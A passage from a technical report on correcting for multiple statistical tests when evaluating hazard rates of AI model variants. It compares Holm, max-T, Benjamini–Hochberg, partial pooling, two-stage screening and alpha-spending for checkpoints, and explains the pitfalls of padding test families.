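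Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, used a max-T test to look for patterns in the mistakes Claude Haiku 4.5 made when finding codes in documents full of linked tables. They checked ten yes/no properties of 80 questions, such as whether the answer needed a long chain of lookups. In each of 499,999 rounds, they shuffled the model's errors once and used that shuffle for all ten properties. Unadjusted tests picked out four properties. Max-T picked out three, and all three held up on another 80 questions. Benjamini–Hochberg at 5%, a method with a looser standard, picked out two, and Bonferroni's method can never find more than Benjamini–Hochberg at the same level. Max-T therefore found more properties than Bonferroni could here, although part of its advantage may come from comparing raw differences in error rates where the other methods used p-values.

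### Testing the most important hazard first

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing α among the tests. The developer ranks the nulls before seeing any data, tests them in that order at the full 5% level, and stops at the first one it fails to reject. To make any false finding, the developer must reject the first true null in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

However, fixed-sequence testing stops at the first non-significant result. In the FDA's example, the first p-value is 0.59 and the second is 0.001, so the second result does not count, although Bonferroni's method would have accepted it. Applied to the ten snapshots, fixed-sequence testing raises seven alarms if the developer happened to rank them by p-value, smallest first, and none if it put the snapshot with 0.31 first.

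This makes the method a poor fit for alarms. A developer that tests for help with biological weapons first and finds nothing significant should not have to disregard strong evidence of a cybersecurity hazard. It suits claims of safety much better. A developer that can't show its model to be below the limit on the gravest hazard has little use for a finding that it is below the limit on a minor one. (If the release requires a pass on every hazard, no correction is necessary in any order. The sequence matters when the developer wants to publish each pass as a claim of its own.)

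The method also works for testing a series of increasingly strict limits. Suppose a variant has no failures in 500 prompts. The developer tests whether its hazard rate is below 2% (p = 0.004%), then below 1% (p = 0.66%), then below 0.5% (p = 8.2%). The third result is not significant, so the developer stops there and can claim a rate below 1% without correcting for multiple tests. The FDA allows the same reasoning when a company first shows that a drug is not much worse than an existing one and then shows that it is better.

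Gatekeeping extends the idea from single tests to groups of tests, so a developer tests a family of lesser hazards only after succeeding on the main family. *Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent* (2026), the plan for a trial with elite athletes, uses this structure. Its first tier contains four hypotheses in a fixed order, beginning with cognitive anxiety, and the researchers test each at the full 5% level only if they have rejected all the earlier nulls. Any results after the first failure count as descriptive. The researchers fix the order in the analysis plan before they lock the data. Without that step the method offers no protection, because anyone could look at the results and pick an order that succeeds.

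### How the methods perform on language-model tests

Arawjo compared eleven ways of handling multiple tests in simulations of small language model evaluations. The data included pass/fail results, continuous scores and ratings from 1 to 5. Each run compared every pair among 3, 5, 10 or 20 models or prompts on 15 to 1,000 shared items. Arawjo ran each combination of settings 500 times. To measure the family-wise error rate (FWER), he made all the models or prompts equally good. To measure power, he made some better than others and counted how often the truly best one differed significantly from every other.

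Shaffer's method, listed in the table, is a version of Holm's for comparing all pairs of models. With three models, if A and B differ, C can't be equal to both, so at most one of the other two null hypotheses is true and the developer can test the next one at the full α. Friedman–Nemenyi, also in the table, ranks the models on each item and compares their average ranks.

| Method | FWER, pass/fail, 15 items | 100 items | 1,000 items | Power, pass/fail | Power, continuous |
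|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.2% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 21.0% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 0.2% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 0.2% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 22.8% | 41.6% |
| Max-T | 3.0% | 3.2% | 4.9% | 21.9% | 40.4% |
| Romano–Wolf (stepwise) | 3.0% | 3.2% | 4.9% | 22.8% | 41.5% |
| Friedman–Nemenyi | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 36.4% |

The power figures are averages over all sample sizes. Holm's method has the same error rates as Bonferroni's because the two share a first step, and when every null hypothesis is true, a false finding requires a rejection at that step. Friedman–Nemenyi performs poorly on pass/fail data because its formula assumes few ties, and most models tie on most items. The other five methods differ in power by less than 2.5 percentage points. Switching from Bonferroni's method to Holm's has no drawback and gives a developer some extra power, but a larger test would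 add far more.

Arawjo recommends the stepwise Romano–Wolf method for 30 or more items and Shaffer's method for fewer. Resampling can produce too many false findings when pass/fail data are very lopsided, so he advises using Shaffer's method for all comparisons if any group has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome. Safety tests often meet this condition. A variant with a hazard rate of 0.5% should fail only two or three times in 500 prompts, which is too few for the bootstrap to estimate how its failures vary. For comparisons with a single reference model, Shaffer's method has no advantage over Holm's, so Holm's is the natural choice.

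Resampling methods are more reliable on larger tests. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports a check on real benchmark results that randomly shuffles the models' scores among the model labels within each item. After the shuffle, no model is truly better than another, so any significant difference is false. Across four benchmarks, each shuffled 200 times, 5.0% to 7.0% of shuffles produced at least one false difference. These rates are compatible with 5%, given the sampling error of 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points. A developer can run the same check on its own results before trusting a correction.

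*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits one statistical model to all the scores at once. It treats the score of language model m on question i as the sum of an overall average, a model effect, a question effect, and noise. Estimating the question effect removes the variation caused by some questions being harder for every model. An overall test, analysis of variance (ANOVA), then checks whether the model effects are all zero.

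Mandujano Reyes simulated four equal models on 400 questions. Uncorrected tests of the six pairs had an FWER of 19.2%, compared with 4.2% with Bonferroni's correction and 5.2% for the ANOVA. Because all four models were equal, the ANOVA result shows only weak control, so he recommends corrected pairwise tests after a significant overall result. He also compared six real models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Of the 15 pairs, 5 differed significantly before correction and 3 after either Bonferroni's or Holm's correction.

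When he tested the pairs inside the fitted model instead, one of those three had a p-value of 0.0034, just above Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033. He reasonably presents this as a sign of how fragile a borderline ranking is, but the difference is still significant under Holm's method. Two pairs had smaller p-values, so Holm's threshold for the third is 0.05/13, or 0.0038.

Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of test items needed to detect a given difference. That number is proportional to (z₁ + z₂)², where z₁ is the normal cut-off for the significance level and z₂ the one for the desired power. For a two-sided test at 5% with 80% power, these are 1.96 and 0.84. For Kotawala's 40 leaderboard comparisons, Bonferroni's correction raises z₁ to 3.23 and multiplies the required sample by about 2.11. Šidák's method would multiply it by 2.10, and Holm's by 2.11 at most. Correction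 left three more pairs unresolved, two with gaps of 2 to 5 percentage points and one with a gap of 5 to 15.

By the same formula, the multiplier is 1.7 for 10 tests, 2.4 for 100 and 3.1 for 1,000. A developer that uses about three times as many prompts can therefore test a thousand variants with the same power it had for one. Adding prompts is harder when people have to grade every answer or when each test is a long task with tools.

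### Errors that correction leaves in place

Every method above assumes that each p-value is valid. If p-values fall below 5% far more than 5% of the time when the null hypothesis is true, a stricter threshold may not help.

Biased judges can produce p-values that are too small. Arawjo tested this on real data by having different language-model judges score the same items, then treating their scores as if they came from different groups, so any difference between the groups was false. A standard paired t-test on the raw scores found a significant difference 79% of the time. The rate fell to 5.3% with prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's bias from a random sample of human-graded items and subtracts it. The test was deliberately harsh, and a bias that affects all variants equally cancels out in a comparison. But if a judge favours, say, the longer answers of one variant,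 it creates a false difference that becomes more significant as more items are tested, until it passes any threshold.

Clustered questions cause a different error. Ten questions about the same passage carry less information than ten unrelated ones, so a formula that treats them as independent gives too small a standard error. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes, the correct standard error of a model's score was on average 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive one, depending on how strong the clustering was. Suppose ten independent two-sided tests each use a standard error that is too small by a factor of 1.4. A Bonferroni correction for a 5% FWER should limit each test's error rate to 0.5%, but the actual rate is 4.5%, and the FWER is 37%. With a factor of 2.1, the FWER is 86%.

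Kotawala found that clustering mattered more than the number of comparisons for the top ten models on MMLU-Pro. The number of unresolved neighbouring pairs stayed at four after Bonferroni's correction, but rose to six after allowing for the grouping of questions into 14 subjects. The number of questions needed to separate the fourth and fifth models rose from 432 to 13,621, more than the test contains, because most of the gap between them came from a few subjects. Other reasonable ways of grouping the questions gave between five and nine unresolved pairs.

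Contaminated test items, which a model has already seen in training, can make one snapshot score better than another even if it is no safer or more capable. The difference in scores is real, so correcting for multiple tests will not remove it. Correction also can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. If a snapshot refuses every harmful request made in a single message, Holm's method can help establish that its refusal rate on such requests is high, but this doesn't show whether the snapshot would comply with a harmful request in the twentieth message of a conversation.

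## Limiting the share of false findings, and choosing between the two standards

A developer that tests 300 fine-tunes and flags 60 for a closer look can usually tolerate a few false alarms. The FWER counts one false alarm among 60 findings as the same failure as a single finding that is false, and controlling it means missing more real hazards. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the share of findings that are false, arguing that one mistake does less damage when many other findings are correct.

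If a developer makes R findings and V of them are false, the false share is V/R, or zero when there are no findings. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of this share:

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)].

When every null hypothesis is true, every finding is false, so the share of false findings is either 0 or 1 and the FDR equals the FWER. Otherwise, the FDR is the same or lower. A method that controls the FWER, such as Holm's, therefore also controls the FDR at the same level.

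### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) keeps the FDR at or below a chosen level q:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value in position i the cut-off i × q/m.
3. Find the last position at which the p-value is at or below its cut-off.
4. Declare a finding for that p-value and for every smaller one, including any that are above their own cut-offs.

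The table shows this procedure applied at q = 5% to the ten snapshots compared earlier with a released model. The last column is for a stricter version, designed for tests that depend on one another in unknown ways.

| Position | p-value | BH cut-off | Benjamini–Yekutieli cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
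| 5 | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.31 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |

BH declares six findings, compared with three for Holm's method and seven for unadjusted tests.

The cut-offs come from an estimate of the share of findings that are false. A developer that accepts every result with a p-value up to a should expect at most a × m false findings, so dividing a × m by the number of findings estimates that share. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their procedure picks the largest a at which this estimate is no more than q. With a = 0.024, the developer expects at most 0.24 false findings among six, or 4.0%. With a = 0.041, it expects at most 0.41 among seven, or 5.9%, which exceeds q.

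The same arithmetic can quickly check other people's results. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) tested 60 combinations of prompt edit type and task type for associations with better or worse answers. Eleven were significant at the uncorrected 5% level, and chance could account for 60 × 0.05 = 3 of them, or 27%. Only two remained significant under BH at 5%, both on tasks that require following a sequence of steps. Adding redundant material was associated with accuracy 6.0 percentage points lower, and asking the model to monitor its own reasoning was associated with accuracy 6.2 points higher. Gong and Wen present their other patterns as exploratory, which is sensible because those results are probably a mixture of real effects and luck.

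The proof for independent tests is short. Take one true null and hold all the other p-values fixed. They determine how many findings, k, BH would make in total if this null were one of them. The null becomes a false finding only if its p-value is at most kq/m, which has probability kq/m at most, and it then adds 1/k to the false share. Its average contribution is therefore at most

(1/k) × (kq/m) = q/m,

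whatever k is. Adding this up over the m₀ true nulls gives an FDR of at most m₀q/m, which cannot exceed q.

### Tests that depend on one another

The proof assumed that the null's own p-value is independent of the other p-values, which determine k. Variants that share test prompts break that assumption. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, proved that BH still works under a condition called positive regression dependence. Roughly, for each true null, a higher p-value must never make high p-values on the other tests less likely. One-sided tests with normal errors meet this condition if every true null's test has a correlation of zero or more with every other test.

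Comparing several variants with one reference model usually satisfies this condition, because those tests are positively correlated. Comparing every pair of models does not, because an unlucky run for model B makes it look worse than both A and C, which gives "A beats B" and "B beats C" errors in opposite directions. Benjamini and Yekutieli cite simulations in which BH still controlled the FDR for all-pairs comparisons, but they had no proof.

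Their second result holds under any dependence between the tests. The developer runs BH with q divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. This sum is 2.93 for ten tests and 5.19 for 100. On the ten snapshots, this stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli version declares one finding. It is a poor choice here because Bonferroni's method declares two and Holm's three, and both give a stronger guarantee, also without any assumption about dependence. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version becomes useful when there are many findings. With 200 tests, its cut-off is higher than Bonferroni's from the sixth-smallest p-value onward.

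The sum also limits BH's FDR, however the tests depend on each other. With ten tests, BH at 5% has an FDR of at most 14.6%.

### What a 5% rate promises about one study

An FDR of 5% means that the share of false findings would average 5% over repetitions of the whole study. The share in any one repetition can be far higher, although people often read the rate as "at most 5% of these findings are false". With six findings, for example, the false share is either zero or at least one in six, about 17%.

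No method can limit the share of false findings in every study. Benjamini and Hochberg point out that if all the null hypotheses are true and the developer makes even one finding, that share is 100%.

Correlation between tests makes the gap between a single study and the average much wider. In an example from MIT's *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* (2015), every null is true and all the tests give the same p-value. BH at 5% rejects no nulls in 95% of studies and all of them in the other 5%. The FDR is exactly 5%, but every finding is false. On average, 20 such tests produce one false finding per study and 1,000 produce 50, whereas independent tests with true nulls produce at most about 0.1, however many there are.

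A developer that needs a guarantee about the particular study can instead control the false discovery exceedance, which means keeping the share of false findings below some level, such as 10%, with a probability of at least 95%. *Multiple testing* applies such a method to 4,088 genes that might affect how much vitamin B2 a bacterium makes. Holm's method finds 53 genes. The exceedance method finds 103, with at least a 95% probability that no more than ten are false. The gain disappears in small families, because with fewer than ten findings even one error exceeds 10%. On the ten snapshots, the exceedance method gives the same three findings as Holm's.

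Controlling the FDR or the exceedance for a whole list does not control it for part of the list. If BH passes 100 variants at 5% and the developer picks the three with the best coding scores, any share of those three could be false.

### Padding the family

BH's cut-off rises with the number of findings, so anyone who can add easy findings can loosen the test for the difficult ones. Suppose the ten nulls were reversed, so that a finding means "safer than the released model", but the p-values stayed the same. A developer that wants a longer list adds 90 comparisons with obvious outcomes and p-values close to zero, such as safety-trained snapshots against a helpful-only version that complies with almost everything.

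The family now has 100 tests, and the original ten occupy positions 91 to 100. The p-value of 0.041 is in position 97, where the cut-off is 97 × 0.05/100 = 0.0485. Seven of the original ten therefore count as findings under BH instead of six, although the evidence for each of them is unchanged.

The guarantee still holds across all 100 tests, but the 90 easy findings keep the false share low even when every error is among the ten snapshots people care about. If none of the ten is really safer and their tests are independent, BH on those ten alone has a 5% chance of declaring any of them safer. Including the 90 easy tests raises that chance to 37%, while the FDR for all 100 tests is only 0.5%.

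This trick doesn't work on Holm's method. After rejecting the 90 easy nulls, it tests the smallest remaining p-value against 0.05/10, as before, and rejects the nulls for the same three snapshots. Bonferroni's cut-off falls to 0.0005, so that method rejects none of the remaining ten.

The same thing can happen without any intent to deceive. Benjamini and Hochberg re-examined a trial that compared two treatments for heart attack on 15 outcomes. The p-value for deaths was 0.0095, which missed Bonferroni's cut-off of 0.0033 but met the BH cut-off of 0.0133 for the fourth-smallest p-value. They count this as a success for their method. But deaths ranked fourth only because three other results, on allergic reactions and bleeding, had smaller p-values. If those three had been unremarkable, the same p-value for deaths would have missed the BH cut-off too.

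When tests are grouped into families in good faith, BH is less sensitive to the families' boundaries than the FWER methods are. Benjamini and Yekutieli show this with a 1979 study of children's exposure to lead, which used 35 measures in three groups: teachers' ratings, intelligence subtests, and verbal processing and reaction times. Critics said that the researchers should have corrected for all 35 together. Hochberg's method finds six effects when it treats the groups separately and only two when it pools them, while BH finds nine either way. Pooling still raises BH's cut-off for the intelligence subtests from 0.004 to 0.012. No subtest had a p-value below 0.02, so this made no difference, but a subtest at 0.01 would have counted as a finding because of the teachers' ratings of behaviour.

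Defining the family by the decision being made, as before, also prevents padding. Nobody was deciding whether the snapshots are safer than a helpful-only version, so those 90 tests don't belong in the family. They can be treated as a separate family, since Benjamini and Yekutieli note that controlling the FDR within each of several families also controls it overall, provided that the families are large and none consists only of true nulls.

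Tampering with existing results can do more damage than adding new ones. Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, studied an attacker who takes a few large p-values from true nulls, c of them, and makes them small before the analysis. Each becomes a false finding and raises the cut-off for the rest. On average, the FDR rises by c divided by the new number of findings, so one altered result adds about 20 percentage points when there are five findings and one point when there are 100. For the ten snapshots, changing the two largest p-values to nearly zero is enough to make the result with p = 0.041 a finding.

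### Leads and clearances

Benjamini and Hochberg described screening as one use of their method. A laboratory that tests many chemicals as possible drugs wants to keep as many good candidates as it can, and false leads matter only because they use up resources in the next round. A safety team that sends suspicious variants to human testers is in the same position. If it flags 60 variants at an FDR of 10%, about six will be false leads that waste the testers' time. Benjamini and Yekutieli suggest that q can be higher than the usual 5% for screening.

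BH can detect many more real effects than Bonferroni's method. In one of Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations, with 32 tests that all had real effects, Bonferroni's method detected 42% of the effects and BH detected 65%. With four tests, two of which had real effects, the figures were 62% and 70%. The choice matters less when the evidence is clear-cut. In the 40 leaderboard comparisons described earlier, Kotawala found that every significant gap above 5 percentage points remained significant under BH, because those p-values were almost zero.

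The FDR is much harder to defend when a finding means "cleared as safe", because the number of errors allowed grows with the number of findings. At an FDR of 10%, an average of one false finding is allowed in ten, and ten in 100, according to the University of Helsinki's *HDS 2. False discovery rate*. A company that clears 200 customers' fine-tunes at an FDR of 5% therefore accepts up to about ten unsafe ones.

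The actual number depends on how many of the fine-tunes are unsafe, because BH's true rate is m₀q/m. Suppose the company tests 1,000 fine-tunes against a 1% limit on the hazard rate, and 800 are exactly at the limit while 200 never fail. With 459 prompts each, BH at 5% clears every fine-tune that has no failures. This lets through all 200 safe ones and, on average, 8 unsafe ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 were unsafe, the average would be far below one. But the company doesn't know the proportion of unsafe fine-tunes in advance, so it can promise only the 5% limit.

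Controlling the FWER at 5% across all 1,000 fine-tunes would require each to get through 986 prompts without a failure. Roughly doubling the testing cuts the expected number of unsafe clearances from 8 to 0.04, and the extra prompts are easy to run in an automated test. The main drawback is that more fine-tunes with a small but non-zero hazard rate would fail. One with a rate of 0.1% passes a 459-prompt test 63% of the time, but a 986-prompt test only 37% of the time.

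Benjamini and Hochberg, who introduced the FDR, made much the same distinction. They give the example of a trial that compares several new treatments with a standard one, after which doctors will adopt one of the treatments found to be better. They say that this calls for control of the FWER, because a single false finding may be the one they adopt. Benjamini and Yekutieli repeat the advice for anyone who will recommend a treatment on the basis of a single experiment. Picking a release candidate from a set of variants is the same kind of decision.

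Another objection to using the FDR for clearances is that it gives every error the same weight. Ten wrong clearances among 200 are a false share of 5%, whether all ten models are slightly over the limit or one of them will help anyone who asks for help making a pathogen.

### Counting the misses

Both standards limit false findings but not misses. In an alarm test, a miss is a hazardous variant that the developer did not flag, and the false non-discovery rate is the expected share of unflagged variants that are hazardous. If T is the number of false nulls that the developer failed to reject, and m − R is the number of tests that produced no finding, the rate is the expected value of T/(m − R), counted as zero when every test produced a finding.

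Suppose a developer tests 100 variants on 500 prompts each, with a 2% limit on the hazard rate. Ninety variants have a rate of exactly 2% and ten have a rate of 4%. BH's cut-off varies with the data, so the table uses a typical value.

| Rule | Failures that trigger an alarm | Hazardous variants caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 90 | Hazardous share of the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted 5% | 16 | 8.5 | 4.2 | 1.7% |
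| BH at 10% | 19 | 6.2 | 0.6 | 4.1% |
| BH at 5% | 21 | 4.4 | 0.1 | 5.9% |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 23 | 2.8 | 0.02 | 7.4% |

Bonferroni's method nearly eliminates false alarms but misses seven of the ten hazardous variants. A developer that reported only "no false alarms expected, FWER controlled at 5%" would leave out those misses and present its worst screen as the most rigorous.

To choose among these rows, the developer has to decide how much each kind of error matters. The MIT notes define the net gain from a set of tests as (R − V) × B − V × C, where B is the benefit of a true finding and C is the harm from a false one. In this example, the unadjusted test is the best of the four if the benefit of catching a hazard is more than about 1.6 times the harm from a false alarm. Bonferroni's is the best only if the harm from a false alarm is about 16 times the benefit of catching a hazard. It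 is hard to think of a safety screen where that would be true. These figures would change with the proportion of hazardous variants, but a developer that estimates B and C even roughly will often find that it chose its 5% level out of habit.

The harm from missing a hazardous variant (B) and the harm from a false alarm (C) also determine when to flag a single variant. The developer should raise an alarm if the probability that the variant is hazardous exceeds C/(B + C). If B is ten times C, the developer should flag any variant that has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being over the limit. A p-value does not give that probability.

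### Partial pooling

A hierarchical Bayesian model does supply it. The developer treats the variants' true hazard rates as draws from a common distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and learns both from the data. Each variant's estimate is then a compromise between its own score y and the group mean. If errors are normal with standard error σ, the estimate is

μ + w(y − μ), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

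Partial pooling, also called shrinkage, moves the estimates towards one another, so fewer of them look extreme. Classical methods instead leave each estimate where it is and require stronger evidence. Gelman, Hill and Yajima argued in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (2012) that partial pooling makes most corrections unnecessary.

Suppose the variants average 2% and their true rates have a standard deviation τ of 0.5 percentage points. With 500 prompts, the standard error σ is 0.63 points and the weight w on a variant's own score is 0.39, so a variant that scores 1.0% gets an estimate of 1.6%. With 5,000 prompts, w rises to 0.86 and the estimate is 1.1%. If the variants all have the same true rate, τ is zero and every estimate is 2%, which is correct.

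The method assumes that the variants are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the scores, the developer has no reason to expect any one variant to score higher or lower than the others. Snapshots from one training run may come close to meeting this assumption. A helpful-only version does not belong in the same group as safety-trained ones, and pooling it with them would make it look safer than it is. The formula also assumes that the true rates follow a normal curve, on which extreme values are very rare.

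That second assumption is dangerous in safety work, where the extreme variant is often the one that matters. Suppose a training error gives one variant a true hazard rate of 5%, and it fails 25 of 500 prompts, as expected. If the developer has estimated μ and τ from a large number of ordinary variants, the model's estimate for this variant is 3.2%, with a 95% interval from 2.4% to 3.9%, which excludes the true rate. The model shrinks the estimate as if most of the excess were due to chance, because the distribution fitted to the ordinary variants doesn't allow for one like this. A developer could also exploit this by adding harmless variants to the group, much as padding exploits BH.

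To reduce the risk, the developer can use a distribution with heavier tails, which shrinks moderate scores but changes extreme ones little. It can also model two kinds of variant, ordinary and faulty, and estimate the probability that each variant is faulty. Finally, it can run more prompts on any variant whose raw score is far from its shrunken score, and it should publish both scores.

Official evaluators have begun to recommend related statistical models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, applies generalized linear mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. It separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on all the similar questions the benchmark might have contained.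 Developers need to know this wider accuracy when they care about prompts they have not tried. It is more uncertain, so two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the wider set.

According to *New Report*, an official NIST summary, the mixed models gave narrower confidence intervals for this broader accuracy than simpler methods did, with similar central estimates. The mixed models need more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check. They also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested AI models averaged about 83% on both a table-reading task and a logical-fallacy task, but on the table task they were more consistent on each question and their scores varied more between questions. More questions would help with the table task, and more runs per question would help with the fallacy task.

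As NIST describes them, these statistical models let the difficulty of the questions vary at random, but not the quality of the language models. The work is good evidence that such statistical models can make fuller use of evaluation data, but it does not test shrinking the variants' estimates towards one another. A developer that wants to do this would have to add the shrinkage and check how well it works when a variant is faulty.

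### Choosing a standard

The table applies when the developer has all its results before applying a correction. If checkpoints arrive one at a time, the developer needs a version of FDR control designed for sequential results.

| Purpose | Null hypothesis | Cost of a false finding | Cost of a miss | Suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen variants for hazards, then retest those flagged | Hazard rate is within the limit | Some extra testing | A hazard goes unexamined | Unadjusted 5%, or BH at 10% if retesting is expensive |
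| Publish a list of variants or prompts that raise the hazard rate | No increase over the reference model | Readers avoid something harmless | The list is incomplete | BH at 5%, with the family fixed in advance |
| Abandon a costly training run because of an alarm | Hazard rate is within the limit | Months of wasted work | A hazardous model moves towards release | Holm or max-T, with enough prompts to keep misses rare |
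| Choose one of several variants to release | Hazard rate is at or above the limit | A hazardous model in use | A safe variant waits for more tests | FWER at 5% or lower across all candidates |
| Clear many fine-tunes at once | Hazard rate is at or above the limit | An unsafe model in use for each error | A customer waits for more tests | FWER; FDR only if each error does little harm and is easy to reverse |
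| Estimate how hazard rates vary across similar variants | None | A lucky score passes for a real difference | Shrinkage hides a faulty variant | Partial pooling, with raw scores alongside |

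## Testing in stages and testing checkpoints as they arrive

The corrections so far are for a developer who runs every test at full size and has all the results before judging any of them. But testing every combination at full size may cost too much, and training keeps producing new checkpoints. The developer can handle both problems and still control the error rate, provided it sets its rules before seeing the data.

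### A cheap screen followed by a strict test

Suppose the limit on the hazard rate is 1%. In the grid of 360 combinations, or cells, from the start of the report, 350 cells are exactly at the limit and the other ten have a rate of 5%. To find those ten, the developer tests every cell on 600 prompts, for a total of 216,000. With Bonferroni's correction for 360 tests, a cell is flagged if it has at least 18 failures, and the developer catches 9.9 of the ten on average.

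A two-stage screen needs far fewer prompts. The developer first runs every cell on 100 prompts and flags those with 3 or more failures. This flags 88% of the hazardous cells and 7.9% of the others, or about 37 cells in all. The developer then runs each flagged cell on 600 new prompts and raises an alarm at 16 or more failures. The first stage takes about 36,000 prompts and the second about 22,000, or 58,000 in total.

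The second stage needs new prompts, because counting the failures that got a cell flagged would carry any bad luck from the first stage into the final result. Guo and Romano (2017), in *Analysis of error control in large scale two-stage multiple hypothesis testing*, warn that a developer must account for the screening stage to control errors. If the stages are independent, *Two-Stage Penalized Regression Screening to Detect Biomarker-Treatment Interactions in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2020) uses a Bonferroni correction for only the m* tests that reach the second stage, each at a level of α/m*. With 37 flags, that level is 0.135%. A cell at the 1% limit has a 0.047% chance of 16 or more failures in 600, so the cut-off of 16 is strict enough for up to 106 flags. The actual FWER is about 1.3%, because a false alarm requires bad luck in both stages (350 × 7.9% × 0.047% = 0.013).

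Cells can share prompts within a stage because Bonferroni's correction allows any dependence between cells. But new prompts do not remove an error that both stages share. If an LLM judge mistakes one variant's style for a hazard in the first stage, it will probably do so again in the second.

| Plan | Cells flagged | Hazardous cells caught, of 10 | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, 161 prompts per cell | – | 4.1 | 58,000 |
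| 100 prompts, flag at 3 failures, then 600 | 37 | 8.8 | 58,000 |
| 200 prompts, flag at 5 failures, then 600 | 28 | 9.7 | 89,000 |
| 100 prompts, flag at 2 failures, then 600 | 102 | 9.6 | 97,000 |
| One stage, 600 prompts per cell | – | 9.9 | 216,000 |

With the same 58,000 prompts, the two-stage screen catches more than twice as many hazardous cells as dividing the prompts equally among all the cells.

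Nearly all of the two-stage design's misses occur in the first stage. Of the ten hazardous cells, the first stage misses 1.18 on average and the second misses 0.014. Flagging at 2 failures instead of 3 catches about 0.8 more hazardous cells on average, but sends 65 more cells to the second stage and adds 39,000 prompts. A first stage of 200 prompts with a cut-off of 5 catches slightly more with fewer prompts, so a developer worried about misses should enlarge the first stage before loosening its cut-off.

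Geneticists faced the same choice when they began to search the whole genome for links to disease. According to *The Role of Family-Based Designs in Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2010), early designs screened on a small sample and retested on a separate one, but pooling both samples in the final analysis was more powerful, even with a correction for every original test. Pooling would add almost no power here, because it can only help cells that the first stage has flagged, and the second stage hardly ever misses those.

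The screen is much weaker against moderate hazards. A cell with a 3% hazard rate has a 58% chance of a flag and a 42% chance of an alarm. An unflagged cell has therefore not passed a safety test, because passing would require rejecting the reversed null.

The same design works when the developer doesn't know which behaviours to test for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after a modification. For each group of related prompts, a language model read about 20 pairs of responses and proposed one difference in behaviour. Another model then used that description to try to tell the two models' responses apart on new prompts, and the researchers applied BH at 5%. On one set of 135 groups, an average of 108 proposed differences passed when the modification was extensive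 training on reasoning, but only 41 passed when it was an edit to the model's stored knowledge. Without the second step, a developer would have reported, on average, 94 differences from the edit that did not pass.

### Checkpoints that arrive during training

Bonferroni's method requires the number of tests, which a developer may not know while training is still running. Alpha-spending solves this by giving each new test a smaller share of α. One common choice for test number t is

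α_t = 6α/(π²t²).

One option is to test the t-th checkpoint at level 6α/(π²t²). The sum of 1/t² over all positive whole numbers is π²/6, so the levels never add up to more than α, however long training goes on. By the union bound, the family-wise error rate (FWER) is then at most α, whatever the dependence between checkpoints. At α = 5%, the first checkpoint is tested at a level of 3.0%, the second at 0.76% and the twentieth at 0.0076%.

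Alpha-spending makes hazardous variants much harder to detect at later checkpoints. On 500 prompts with a 2% limit, the twentieth checkpoint needs 25 failures to raise an alarm, and the developer catches a variant with a 4% hazard rate only 15% of the time. If the developer had known there would be twenty checkpoints and divided α equally among them, it would have caught the variant 44% of the time. Even a generous upper bound on the number of checkpoints helps. A developer that expects at most 50 can test each one at the 0.1% level, which is more than alpha-spending allows from the sixth onward. It can also set aside part of α for the final release candidate, which is usually among the last checkpoints and matters most.

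For alarms that only lead to more testing, the developer can control the FDR instead. Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine introduced in 2008, treats α as a budget for testing. *SAFFRON* (Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which the budget starts at α. A test at level a that raises no alarm reduces the budget by a/(1−a), and every alarm after the first adds α. The budget can never fall below zero. More alarms justify a larger budget because controlling the FDR allows more false findings when there are more findings.

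A related method called LORD keeps the sum of all levels so far, divided by the number of alarms, at or below α. That ratio estimates the share of false alarms, much as BH's does. To apply it, the developer picks a starting budget W₀ below α and a declining sequence γ₁, γ₂, … that adds up to 1. If the alarms so far came at tests τ₁, τ₂, and so on, the next level is

α_t = W₀γ_t + (α − W₀)γ_(t−τ₁) + α(γ_(t−τ₂) + γ_(t−τ₃) + …).

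Each alarm starts a new stream of spending, which is largest immediately afterwards and then fades.

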